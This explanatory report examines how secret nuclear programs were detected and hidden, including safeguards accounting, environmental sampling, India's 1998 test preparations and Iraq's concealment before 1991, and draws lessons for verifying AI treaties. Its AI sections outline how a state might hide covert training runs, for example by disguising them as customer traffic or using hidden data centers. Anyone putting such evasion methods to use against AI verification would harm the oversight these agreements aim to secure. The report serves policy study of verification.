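# Detecting secret weapons programs: lessons for verifying AI agreements

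## What counts as detecting a secret weapons program, and what would a secret AI project be?

A secret weapons program is a state's effort to develop or make weapons while hiding the work from other governments, usually because the state has promised not to do it. The best-known cases are nuclear. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, uses accounting, inspections and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that these countries comply.

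UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research center, defines verification as gathering and analyzing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence in a similar way. A long-standing worry is that a government could sign an agreement, show inspectors everything it had declared, and continue the banned work somewhere else.

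### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs some kilograms of a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and in practice that means uranium or plutonium.

Natural uranium has to be enriched before it can fuel a bomb, because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to a few percent, while weapon designers prefer around 90%. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as high enriched, and uranium enriched to less than that as low enriched.

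Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The state must then chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. A state that makes weapons from enriched uranium therefore has to hide an enrichment plant, while one that uses plutonium has to hide a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

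Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting the nuclear material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them easier to track than most things. For both reasons, safeguards track the material.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

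Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a bomb can require less material than these figures, which people often mistake for the minimum. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium, where the IAEA uses 8. The IAEA times its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between two visits. If it used 4 kilograms, inspectors would have to come about twice as often, so its figure reflects a compromise over budgets as well as physics.

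Detection also has to be early, and how early depends on the material a state holds. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or high enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days. It would need one to three weeks starting from oxides and other compounds, one to three months from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium. These deliberately cautious estimates assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs and has the rest of the weapon ready. On these estimates, a state with a stock of metal could finish the components between inspections held three months apart.

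### Declared and undeclared

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out what a state must report. It is the model for the safeguards agreements that NPT members without nuclear weapons must conclude. The state lists all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, then reports changes in its stock on a similar monthly schedule. It also provides design information on each nuclear facility: its location, purpose, capacity and layout, and how material moves through it.

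The IAEA calls a facility undeclared if a state had to report it and did not. This includes plants still under construction and plants already shut. Whether a plant under construction counts therefore depends on when the state had to report it. Under the original rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully spend years building a plant without telling anyone. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board approved a stricter rule that requires states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

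At declared sites the checking resembles a stock audit. For each area of a plant, inspectors compare the books with a physical count:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock found at the closing count

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. The books show 110. If a count finds 108, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is a quarter of a significant quantity. The state may have stolen the plutonium, or the scales may be imprecise, so the model agreement requires the IAEA to give limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

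An audit of this kind tests correctness, meaning whether what the state declared is true. Inspectors learn very little from it about completeness, meaning whether the state declared everything, because uranium that was never recorded doesn't affect the balance at any declared plant.

Looking for what a state left out of its declaration is different from checking what it declared. At a declared plant, the inspector has an address, a set of drawings and an expected quantity, so a lie tends to show up as a discrepancy. Someone looking for an undeclared plant has a whole country to search and no expected quantity, and finding nothing may mean that there is nothing or that the search went to the wrong places. The 1972 model lets the IAEA ask for a "special inspection", at additional locations if necessary, when a state's information is inadequate, but inspectors need some reason to name a location.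 According to Baker, that reason often comes from tips that national intelligence agencies pass on voluntarily, which inspectors combine with what they can work out themselves before investigating the suspect site.

The duty always formally covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, reported or not. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in practice the system concentrated on declared material in declared facilities until Iraq's secret program was discovered in 1991. That discovery led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

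### Four things that pass for "detection"

Histories of a hidden program often give one date on which the world found out. Usually several separate events lie behind it.

A tip-off is the first information that points to a secret program, such as a photograph of an odd building, an order for unusual parts, or a remark by an employee. Confirmation is later evidence that establishes what the program is. Years can pass between the two, and many tip-offs are never confirmed.

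Public proof, meaning evidence that a government or inspectorate can show to others, is a further step. Intelligence agencies withhold material to protect their sources. Under the 1972 model agreement, the IAEA may share specific findings only with its board and with staff who need them. It may publish even summaries of a state's nuclear holdings only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. A few officials can therefore be certain that a program exists when nobody can yet prove it publicly.

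Detection also has to lead to a response in time to matter. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that perfect verification is neither achievable nor necessary. Their test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation "in time for action to be taken". Discovering a program after the first bomb exists fails this test, however good the evidence. Discovering it early and then debating it for a decade arguably fails too, though in that case the fault lies with governments. The IAEA can do little beyond reporting, but its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council without proof that a bomb exists. The board only has to find that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

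Observers can miss a secret program that exists (a false negative) or report one that doesn't (a false positive). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, since an analyst who acts on weaker evidence will catch more real programs but also accuse more innocent states. Because real programs are rare, even a fairly accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suspicious sites are genuine, and a method flags 90% of the genuine ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 9 of the 10 but also raises about 50 false alarms, so more than four in five of its accusations are wrong. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, and it explains why a single tip-off is weak evidence even from a good source.

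Evidence of a hidden program reaches outsiders by a limited number of channels.

| Channel | How it works |
|---|---|
| Inspections | International inspectors visit a site, compare it with the state's reports and examine its records |
| Measurements and samples | Instruments weigh and assay nuclear material; laboratories look for telltale particles in dust, soil, water or air (environmental sampling) |
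| National technical means | A state watches another with its own satellites and sensors and intercepts its signals |
| Trade records | Orders, export licenses and shipping papers show who bought sensitive equipment |
| Spies | Agents inside a program, or close to it, pass information to a foreign government |
| Defectors and dissidents | Insiders leave and talk, or opponents of a government publish what they have learned |
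| Open sources | Journalists, researchers and campaign groups piece together public documents and commercial satellite images |

These channels differ in speed and reliability. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that non-governmental groups can publish at once and without diplomatic caution, but that their information may be wrong or incomplete because they depend almost entirely on open sources. Mayhew and colleagues argue that no single method is a "golden key" and that a verification system is strong when its methods support one another. For example, inspectors can use a satellite image to decide where to go, then use a dust sample to find out what went on inside.

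### What an AI agreement might limit

Agreements to restrict AI development along these lines have so far only been proposed. The proposals are based on how developers build the most capable models. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips in one or more data centers process huge amounts of data for months, adjusting the model as they go. "AI compute" means these chips and the work they do. A training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

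One draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cap the FLOP used in training and put AI chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. The draft relies on AI chips being expensive and specialized, and on frontier development requiring thousands of them. In this plan, the chips are meant to serve the same role as uranium and plutonium in nuclear safeguards.

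The draft would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses candidates for restriction, including work on general-purpose AI capabilities, possibly chip design, and anything that would undermine verification, such as methods for spreading a training run over many scattered sites. The paper leaves open exactly where to draw the line.

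*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists milder rules, including requirements to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, to disclose them, or to halt work on a model while it poses unmanageable risks. Under such rules, a large training run may be legal, but hiding it or lying about what it produced would be a violation.

A covert AI project is AI development carried out in secret, in breach of such an agreement. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale projects, which they define as those using thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they accept that smaller violations could escape detection. A violator could in principle do the same amount of work with fewer chips by running them for longer. For example, 5,000 chips running for three months do 15,000 chip-months of work, as do 500 chips running for thirty months. The longer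 project would have a smaller footprint, but there would be more time for someone to reveal it.

Their framework, which they adapted from one the IAEA uses, separates declared from undeclared activity. Verifiers first check that the declared uses of AI compute are what the owner claims and that they obey the rules. Then they must establish that there are no undeclared uses, and here Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways to cheat:

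- **Undeclared use of known data centers.** Inspectors have the address and can count the chips. The violator has to hide what the chips are doing, for example by passing off a forbidden training run as ordinary customer traffic.
- **Hidden data centers or chips.** The violator has to hide the hardware itself, whether in a secret building, in an unreported part of a known site, or in small lots over many places under one owner's control.

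The nuclear counterparts are secretly producing plutonium in a reactor that inspectors visit and running a reactor they don't know about. A sensible violator will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching the method that is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing misuse of a known data center but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, the overall chance would be about 30%. They note an exception for violators who combine small violations of several kinds.

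Forbidden research would be harder to detect. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on chips because the alternatives are harder to count. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up very little space. A state that broke only the research rules might have little to hide beyond some people, their notes and a modest number of experiments.

AI differs from the nuclear case in two ways. First, enriching uranium to 90% is suspicious in itself, whereas the same chip can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues warn that determining how a data center is used is much harder than locating it. Second, eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are today, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as chips and algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations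 of a fixed size indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while governments prepare defenses.

How much we can learn about such projects from the nuclear and biological record depends on its details. Four matter most in each case: what the state hid, which channel gave the tip-off, which channel confirmed it, and how long detection took. Detection has two lengths, the time from the start of the hidden work to the tip-off and the time from that start to the confirmation, where historians can date the start.

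## What physical traces does secret weapons work leave, and how do states hide them?

Making the material for a nuclear weapon takes heat, chemicals and machinery, and some trace usually escapes from the plant. Satellites can measure some of these traces, and inspectors can collect others by wiping surfaces with a cloth. How much escapes depends on the process, so a state that can choose between processes has some control over how visible its work is.

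### Reactors and reprocessing plants

A running reactor is the hardest of these plants to hide. Nearly all the energy from fission ends up as heat, which the operators have to release through a river, the sea or cooling towers. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimates that a reactor making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect that. In 1986 the United States saw steam rising from the cooling tower of a small North Korean reactor, which confirmed that the reactor had started up, according to the study's chapter *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*.

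The committee's claim that hiding plutonium production is "practically impossible" may be too strong. A reactor gives off no heat until it runs, so during construction observers can look only for the buildings and deliveries. A reactor that makes less plutonium also gives off less heat. By the committee's ratio, one making a significant quantity a year would emit about 25 megawatts.

The state must then extract the plutonium from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant, which is much easier to disguise than a reactor. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, notes that such a plant has no distinctive heat signature. Its thick shielding walls might attract attention during construction, but a state could fit the equipment into an existing factory, using steel tanks like those wineries and dairies buy. In theory, workers could build this improvised version in four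 to six months. According to one design study, it could separate up to one significant quantity of plutonium a week, though the staff would receive high radiation doses.

Either kind of plant releases gases that were sealed inside the fuel rods, because workers cut up the rods and dissolve them in nitric acid. The most useful of these gases for detection is krypton-85, which is radioactive with a half-life of 10.8 years. It hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out of the air. By Schoeppner's figures, used fuel containing 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium also holds about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, and routine operation releases all of the krypton-85 through the stack but less than a milligram of the plutonium.

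Intelligence agencies were measuring krypton-85 early in the Cold War. British Canberra aircraft flew over the Soviet Union at more than 6 kilometers and collected air in pressure bottles, which laboratories at home analyzed for the gas. In the 1980s independent scientists estimated the whole Soviet plutonium stockpile from published measurements of the northern atmosphere. They took the total krypton-85, corrected for decay, and subtracted the known American share, which left a remainder that was mostly Soviet.

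The same calculation would be much harder today because decades of reprocessing, much of it civilian, have left a high background of krypton-85 worldwide. A small plant's plume soon becomes hard to distinguish from it.

### Enrichment, and what the centrifuge changed

Enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when gently heated. If it leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride particles and hydrogen fluoride. Many ordinary factories emit hydrogen fluoride, and uranium compounds occur in nature, so finding these chemicals is weak evidence of enrichment by itself. The share of uranium-235 in the particles is distinctive, but someone has to collect the particles to measure it.

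From a distance, the main clues are a plant's size and electricity use. Both were enormous for gaseous diffusion, the first method states used on a large scale, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that throws the slightly heavier uranium-238 toward its wall, removed these clues. Milan (2025), in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, reproduces Kemp's comparison between the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a centrifuge plant able to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. The table shows this comparison beside the National Research Council's estimates.

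| Plant | Output | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | US wartime program | 44 acres (about 178,000 square meters) under one roof | Nearly three times the electricity used by Detroit |
| Plutonium reactor | 10 significant quantities a year | Large, with special features | About 250 megawatts of heat |
| Centrifuge plant | 10 significant quantities a year | About 10,000 square meters, 10,000 machines | About 0.3 megawatts of electricity |
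| Small centrifuge plant | One bomb a year | A high-school cafeteria | One diesel generator |

The third row follows from three assumptions. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and the committee assumes 200 of them for each kilogram of highly enriched uranium. Producing ten significant quantities, or 250 kilograms, a year therefore takes 50,000 units. At 5 units per machine a year, that requires 10,000 centrifuges. At 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, they use 2.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 285 kilowatts. A diffusion plant uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, so it would draw close to 14 megawatts for the same output, about fifty times as much as the centrifuges. The reactor's heat output is more than eight hundred times the centrifuges' draw.

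The centrifuge plant uses about 30 watts per square meter of floor, which is ordinary for an industrial building. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on nuclear weapons, reported that the long, warm halls of a Chinese diffusion plant stood out as white rectangles in images from Landsat 8, a civilian satellite. According to the blog, a centrifuge plant probably would not show up at all.

In 1960 John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that if a country built a centrifuge plant, there would be "no effects of the operation which would easily disclose the plant". Kemp quotes him in a chapter of Sokolski's 2014 collection *Moving Beyond Pretense*. A contractor concluded in a report that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, obtained the report decades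 later. By Kemp's count, 14 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help, and groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes in one or two years. Building centrifuges domestically also leaves fewer foreign orders to trace.

Kemp holds that centrifuges make it enormously difficult to detect a secret program, and that governments should work on states' motives instead of their access to technology. The 2005 committee was more optimistic. It conceded that a centrifuge plant could pass for a commercial building, but judged that a complete secret program would very likely be detected early. Producing ten significant quantities a year takes 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium, which someone must mine or import, and the committee thought that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people, any one of whom might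 talk. It also assumed an agreement under which states declare all their nuclear sites and inspectors can visit suspicious sites. The two positions are closer than they look, because neither expects anyone to find a centrifuge hall by its heat or electricity use, and the committee's optimism depends on spies, defectors, trade records and inspections.

### From a swipe to an isotope ratio

Secret nuclear activity is harder to hide once inspectors have a building to visit. Work with uranium or plutonium scatters microscopic particles, which settle on ledges, pipes and ventilation grilles, even in rooms where nobody handled the material. The IAEA began using environmental sampling in the 1990s to detect these particles.

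An inspector in fresh gloves wipes a surface with a clean cloth or piece of filter paper, seals it in a bag and labels it. Gloves and bags matter because a few stray particles from another plant would ruin the result. The sample goes to the IAEA's own laboratory or to one in a network of member-state laboratories. Technicians first screen it for radioactivity, then either dissolve the whole swipe and measure its average composition or find individual particles and measure each separately.

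Measuring particles one at a time is slower than measuring the whole swipe together, but much more revealing. Suppose a swipe carries 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one is 90% uranium-235. The average is about 0.81% uranium-235, compared with 0.72% for natural uranium, and a state might explain away such a small difference. Measured alone, the enriched particle can't be passed off as natural uranium. It may be only a thousandth of a millimeter across, but it still gives the laboratory some ten billion uranium atoms to work with.

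A mass spectrometer knocks atoms out of the particle, gives them an electric charge and sends them through a field. The field bends the paths of lighter atoms more than those of heavier ones, so a detector can count each isotope. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-235 for every 138 atoms of uranium-238. Uranium enriched to 90% has nine atoms of uranium-235 for every atom of uranium-238.

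The isotopes in a plutonium sample show how it was produced and when it was last separated from spent fuel. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so their ratio shows how heavily the operators used the fuel. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so analysts can use the amount present to date the last separation. They can then compare that date with what the state declared, as they did in North Korea.

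The 2005 committee thought it highly likely that sampling at a suspect site would expose any significant enrichment or reprocessing there. But a swipe sample shows only that material was on a surface, not who put it there. Second-hand equipment can carry particles from its previous owner, a possibility that became a central dispute in Iran. The IAEA's research priorities include better ways to date samples and to trace their origin through impurities, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021).

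### Searching a whole region

Sampling is much less effective when nobody knows where to sample. In 1999 a group of experts from 26 member states reported to the IAEA on whether fixed air-sampling stations could detect an undeclared plant. They used a million square kilometers of the Middle East as the test case. They first ruled out land too far from roads, power lines and towns to support a plant, which left 15% of the area.

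Reprocessing would be easier to detect than centrifuge enrichment. Krypton-85 from a small reprocessing plant would be detectable more than 100 kilometers downwind in stable weather, and 26 stations would cover 85% of the remaining land, with a 95% chance of catching at least one weekly release. The experts estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at the top of that range, the same 26 stations would cover only 2% of the land, or about 3,000 square kilometers.

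Schoeppner tested a search for krypton that takes samples at random places instead of at fixed stations. Checking 10 million square kilometers, roughly the size of China or the United States, with 90% certainty would take about 50 samples a day, or one for every area the size of Great Britain. If a plant separated only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, 50 samples a day would detect it about half the time, and 90% certainty would require about 150.

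After a positive reading, analysts would still have to look for the source by running weather models backward from the sampler, and the area to search widens with distance. There are also political obstacles, according to the 2021 report. Air samples can expose legitimate nuclear work that a country would prefer to keep private, and a government with something to hide can refuse access to the best locations. The Additional Protocol allows wide-area sampling in principle, but Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system, partly because of the cost and partly because simple countermeasures might defeat it.

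### Germs, and bombs already made

Biological weapons work leaves less to measure than even a centrifuge plant does. Bacteria give off no radiation, and they grow at around body temperature, on an ordinary power supply, in fermenters much like those that produce vaccines or antibiotics. There is also no equivalent of a significant quantity to account for, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial. Inspectors who get inside can swab drains and air filters and test for an organism's DNA, but steam and bleach destroy most of the evidence, and a positive result may have an innocent explanation. The anthrax bacterium lives in soil in many countries, and a vaccine laboratory has good reason to keep a dangerous strain. Suspicious signs tend to involve scale or purpose, such as far more fermentation capacity than a country's vaccine program could use, or machines for milling dried bacteria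 into particles small enough to inhale.

Finished nuclear weapons are also hard to detect. Their radiation is detectable only within about 100 meters, and shielding shortens that distance. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of them. The 2005 committee therefore asked how much an existing nuclear power could leave out of a declaration if inspectors had only production records and a physical count.

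How much nuclear material a state could hide depends on how accurately inspectors can account for its stock. The committee put the uncertainty at no less than 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium, but warned against assuming that a state could safely hide that much. If inspectors can estimate a 100-ton stock to within 2 tons, a state that hides the full 2 tons has about an even chance of being noticed, while one that hides 0.4 tons escapes notice 94% of the time. On this basis, the committee judged that Russia and the United States could each confidently hide enough material for several hundred weapons, Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two at most. These figures overstate what a state could hide in practice because they leave out spies, satellites and defectors.

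### Methods of concealment

Intelligence officers use the term "denial and deception" for hiding evidence from observers and feeding them false evidence. The methods are old and fairly few, and each works against particular channels of evidence.

A cover story gives visible activity an innocent explanation, and the best ones are largely true. According to Kemp, many early centrifuge programs were officially meant to produce fuel for power stations, but their governments also understood that the machines would bring them close to a bomb. A cover story protects against satellites and casual visitors, and it can also deceive the workforce if managers divide the work so that few people know its purpose.

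A state can hide a plant from cameras by putting it underground, roofing over a telltale shape, or using an ordinary-looking building without fences or guard towers. A buried plant must still release any waste heat or krypton it produces, and digging creates spoil and truck traffic that satellites can photograph. If an activity is brief or movable, the state can schedule it around satellite passes, which anyone with the orbital data can compute.

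Before inspectors arrive, a state may demolish a building, remove the topsoil, or strip, repaint and retile a room. Cleaning works poorly against particle analysis because a laboratory needs only a few grains of material, so nearly all of it has to be removed. Managers may also coach employees on what to tell inspectors and have an official sit in on interviews. The 2005 committee recommended confidential interviews, and national laws that require citizens to report violations and protect those who do.

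Falsifying records is the most demanding of these methods because the numbers must be consistent. In the committee's example, an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 4 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, containing 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of waste containing the other 3.5. Anyone who deletes the 4 kilograms from the books must also alter the figures for the feed or the waste, and inspectors can still measure the waste in its cylinders. Forensic tests can reveal recent changes to paper documents. Archived satellite photographs may show trucks at the gate in a month when the plant was logged as idle.

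### India, May 1998

India combined several of these methods at one site to hide its preparations for the nuclear tests of May 1998. It had never joined the NPT, and its first test in 1974 had shown that it could build a nuclear device, so it had to hide only the preparations for new tests. These took place at Pokhran, a desert range in Rajasthan that American satellites photographed regularly.

An earlier attempt had failed. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* recounts that on 15 December 1995 the *New York Times* reported that US satellites had seen suspicious activity at the range. When Indian officials asked for the evidence, the US ambassador showed them satellite images of vehicles and test equipment on the move. India suspended its preparations, but according to Clark (2021), who writes in a journal for former intelligence officers, it had also learned what had revealed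 them.

Indian press accounts describe what changed. DailyO reports that the teams worked at night and put everything back in place before dawn, after rehearsing for a year and a half. If so, the rehearsals began long before the government that ordered the tests took office, less than two months before the tests. Scientists visited in army uniform with false identity cards, posing as members of an engineer regiment. According to The Quint, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, later India's president, went by Major General Prithviraj. Geospatial World says that the satellite photographs were taken six to twenty-four hours apart and that the daytime ones appeared to show routine maintenance. Rediff reported that month that officials had chosen a Monday afternoon for the tests because the American analysts would be off duty. The EurAsian Times claims that India also staged missile preparations on its east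 coast to draw the satellites away, but there is less evidence for this.

On 11 May 1998, India set off three nuclear devices underground, and seismic stations were the first to detect the explosions. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes a US official as saying, "We had zero warning."

Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, noted that within a week, explanations for the failure to detect India's test preparations ranged from negligence in Washington to masterful Indian deception, with sandstorms also blamed. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reported that earlier pictures had shown nothing unusual, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert on the Sunday night when the first clear signs arrived. The National Security Archive likewise concludes that satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had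 analyzed them in time. India's concealment was therefore imperfect, but it made analysts less vigilant, and they missed the final hours of preparation, which were the hardest to hide. The strongest clue was public, because India's new governing party had campaigned on building nuclear weapons.

The case is only a partial precedent for hiding a whole program. India had to hide activity at one known site from overhead cameras, with no inspectors on the ground. It also had to keep the secret only until the explosion, whereas a production plant has to stay hidden for years.

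### What hiding costs

Most concealment slows the work down. A crew that digs only after dark, and spends part of the night restoring the ground, takes far longer than one that works around the clock. Engineers can trap the krypton-85 gas that reprocessing releases, usually by cooling it until it condenses, and have captured 99% or more in trials. But Schoeppner points out that no reprocessing plant is believed to do this routinely, so a secret plant would be running a prototype. The trapping equipment could hold up the whole line, and a failure could release the stored gas all at once. The state could instead let the fuel age before reprocessing it, but half the krypton-85 remains after almost eleven years.

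Efforts to hide a program also create new evidence. The 2005 committee suggested that auditors look for suspiciously regular production figures, and it considered proof of falsified records convincing evidence of cheating. It expected other governments to treat a refused inspection as an admission of guilt if the accuser had presented a serious case.

Inferring a weapons program from a government's refusal to admit inspectors is risky. Governments also keep inspectors out to protect conventional military secrets, commercial designs or their own prestige, and an analyst who already suspects a weapons program can easily read any refusal as proof of one.

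## How did Iraq hide a nuclear program from inspectors before 1991?

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center near Baghdad, which Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. Over the next decade, Iraq built a secret enrichment and weapons program. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Davis and Kay both served on the teams that uncovered the program after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, IAEA inspectors had visited Tuwaitha about twice a year and found nothing wrong.

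### Why nobody was looking for magnets

Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who seems to have led the program, told inspectors that the government turned from reactors to enrichment after Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. He said enrichment would also train engineers and build industries with other uses. Jaffar had an interest in blaming Israel, and nobody has established what Iraq meant to do with Osirak. But the switch also suited a government that wanted to hide its work, because reactors are hard to conceal.

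From 1982, Iraqi scientists explored nearly every known way of enriching uranium. They dropped gaseous diffusion partly because they doubted they could buy the equipment without attracting attention. They put most of their effort into electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). An EMIS machine, or calutron, uses a magnetic field to bend a beam of uranium so that its two main isotopes land in separate pockets.

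A calutron is slow because its beam carries little uranium. Iraq designed its beams to carry 150 milliamps and run 55% of the time. At that rate, one beam of natural uranium delivers at most about 46 grams of uranium-235 a year, so producing a significant quantity in a year would take more than 500 beams.

The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb program, then abandoned them for diffusion. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, and most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, objects that this view ignored 46 years of progress in computers, magnets and particle accelerators. Iraqi engineers used modern electronic controls to shorten the pauses between batches. They also had cheap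 hydroelectric power, much of it unused, so inefficiency mattered less to them than it had to the Americans.

The purchases also attracted little attention. Export controls did not cover the materials for calutrons, and any research laboratory could buy them. The magnets' huge iron cores might have revealed the project, so Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered them from Europe as rough castings, and Iraqi factories machined them to their final shape.

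Western governments knew that Iraq wanted a bomb. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that their intelligence agencies had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years and that the European press often discussed them. Iraq bought enough aluminum tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings. The centrifuge program was real but smaller than the electromagnetic one. It also matched what analysts expected, which probably made them less likely to look for anything else. Davis and Kay add that concealment may have been easier because the United States favored Iraq in its war with Iran.

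### What the inspectors could see

At Tuwaitha, the IAEA inspected two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. Thorne, who led one of the 1991 inspection missions, notes that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors' job was to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, including highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel, and they found the fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq tested several generations of calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, elsewhere on the site.

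Iraq's uranium accounts balanced because the secret work used uranium that Iraq had never reported to inspectors. Iraq later admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from phosphate ore that Iraq processed at Al Qaim, a fertilizer plant near the Syrian border.

Inspectors had no routine right to enter the other buildings. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection, but Davis and Kay report that it had never done so. They also knew of no NPT member that had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so the officials who suspected Iraq had no working channel for sharing information with the inspectors who regularly visited Tuwaitha.

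Iraq also cheated inside the safeguarded part of the site. From 1988 its scientists evaded the rules at their Soviet-built reactor. In one case, they put uranium into a fuel bundle meant only for display and irradiated it. They separated about 3 grams of plutonium from this uranium and another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, far below what the accounting system was designed to detect. An expert quoted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has said that Iraq's declarations "may have been correct, but they certainly were not complete", although the plutonium suggests that they were not entirely correct either.

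Inspectors never visited the production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. The 180-day rule let Iraq start building it without announcing it, but Iraq did not declare it even when uranium arrived. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 meters, and the plant's substation could supply 175 megawatts, hundreds of times what a centrifuge plant with a similar purpose would use. But the power line ran underground, and Tarmiya had no air defenses or rows of fences, because the army had closed off the surrounding area. During the war, American analysts thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant.

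### The search in 1991

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq held foreigners as human shields at strategic sites, including Tuwaitha, and released them in December. In an often-repeated account, American scientists examined the hostages' clothing and found uranium particles that pointed to electromagnetic enrichment. If the account is true, this was the first physical clue to the calutrons. But neither Davis and Kay nor Thorne mentions it, and the early bombing of Tarmiya suggests that nobody had yet connected such a clue to the plant.

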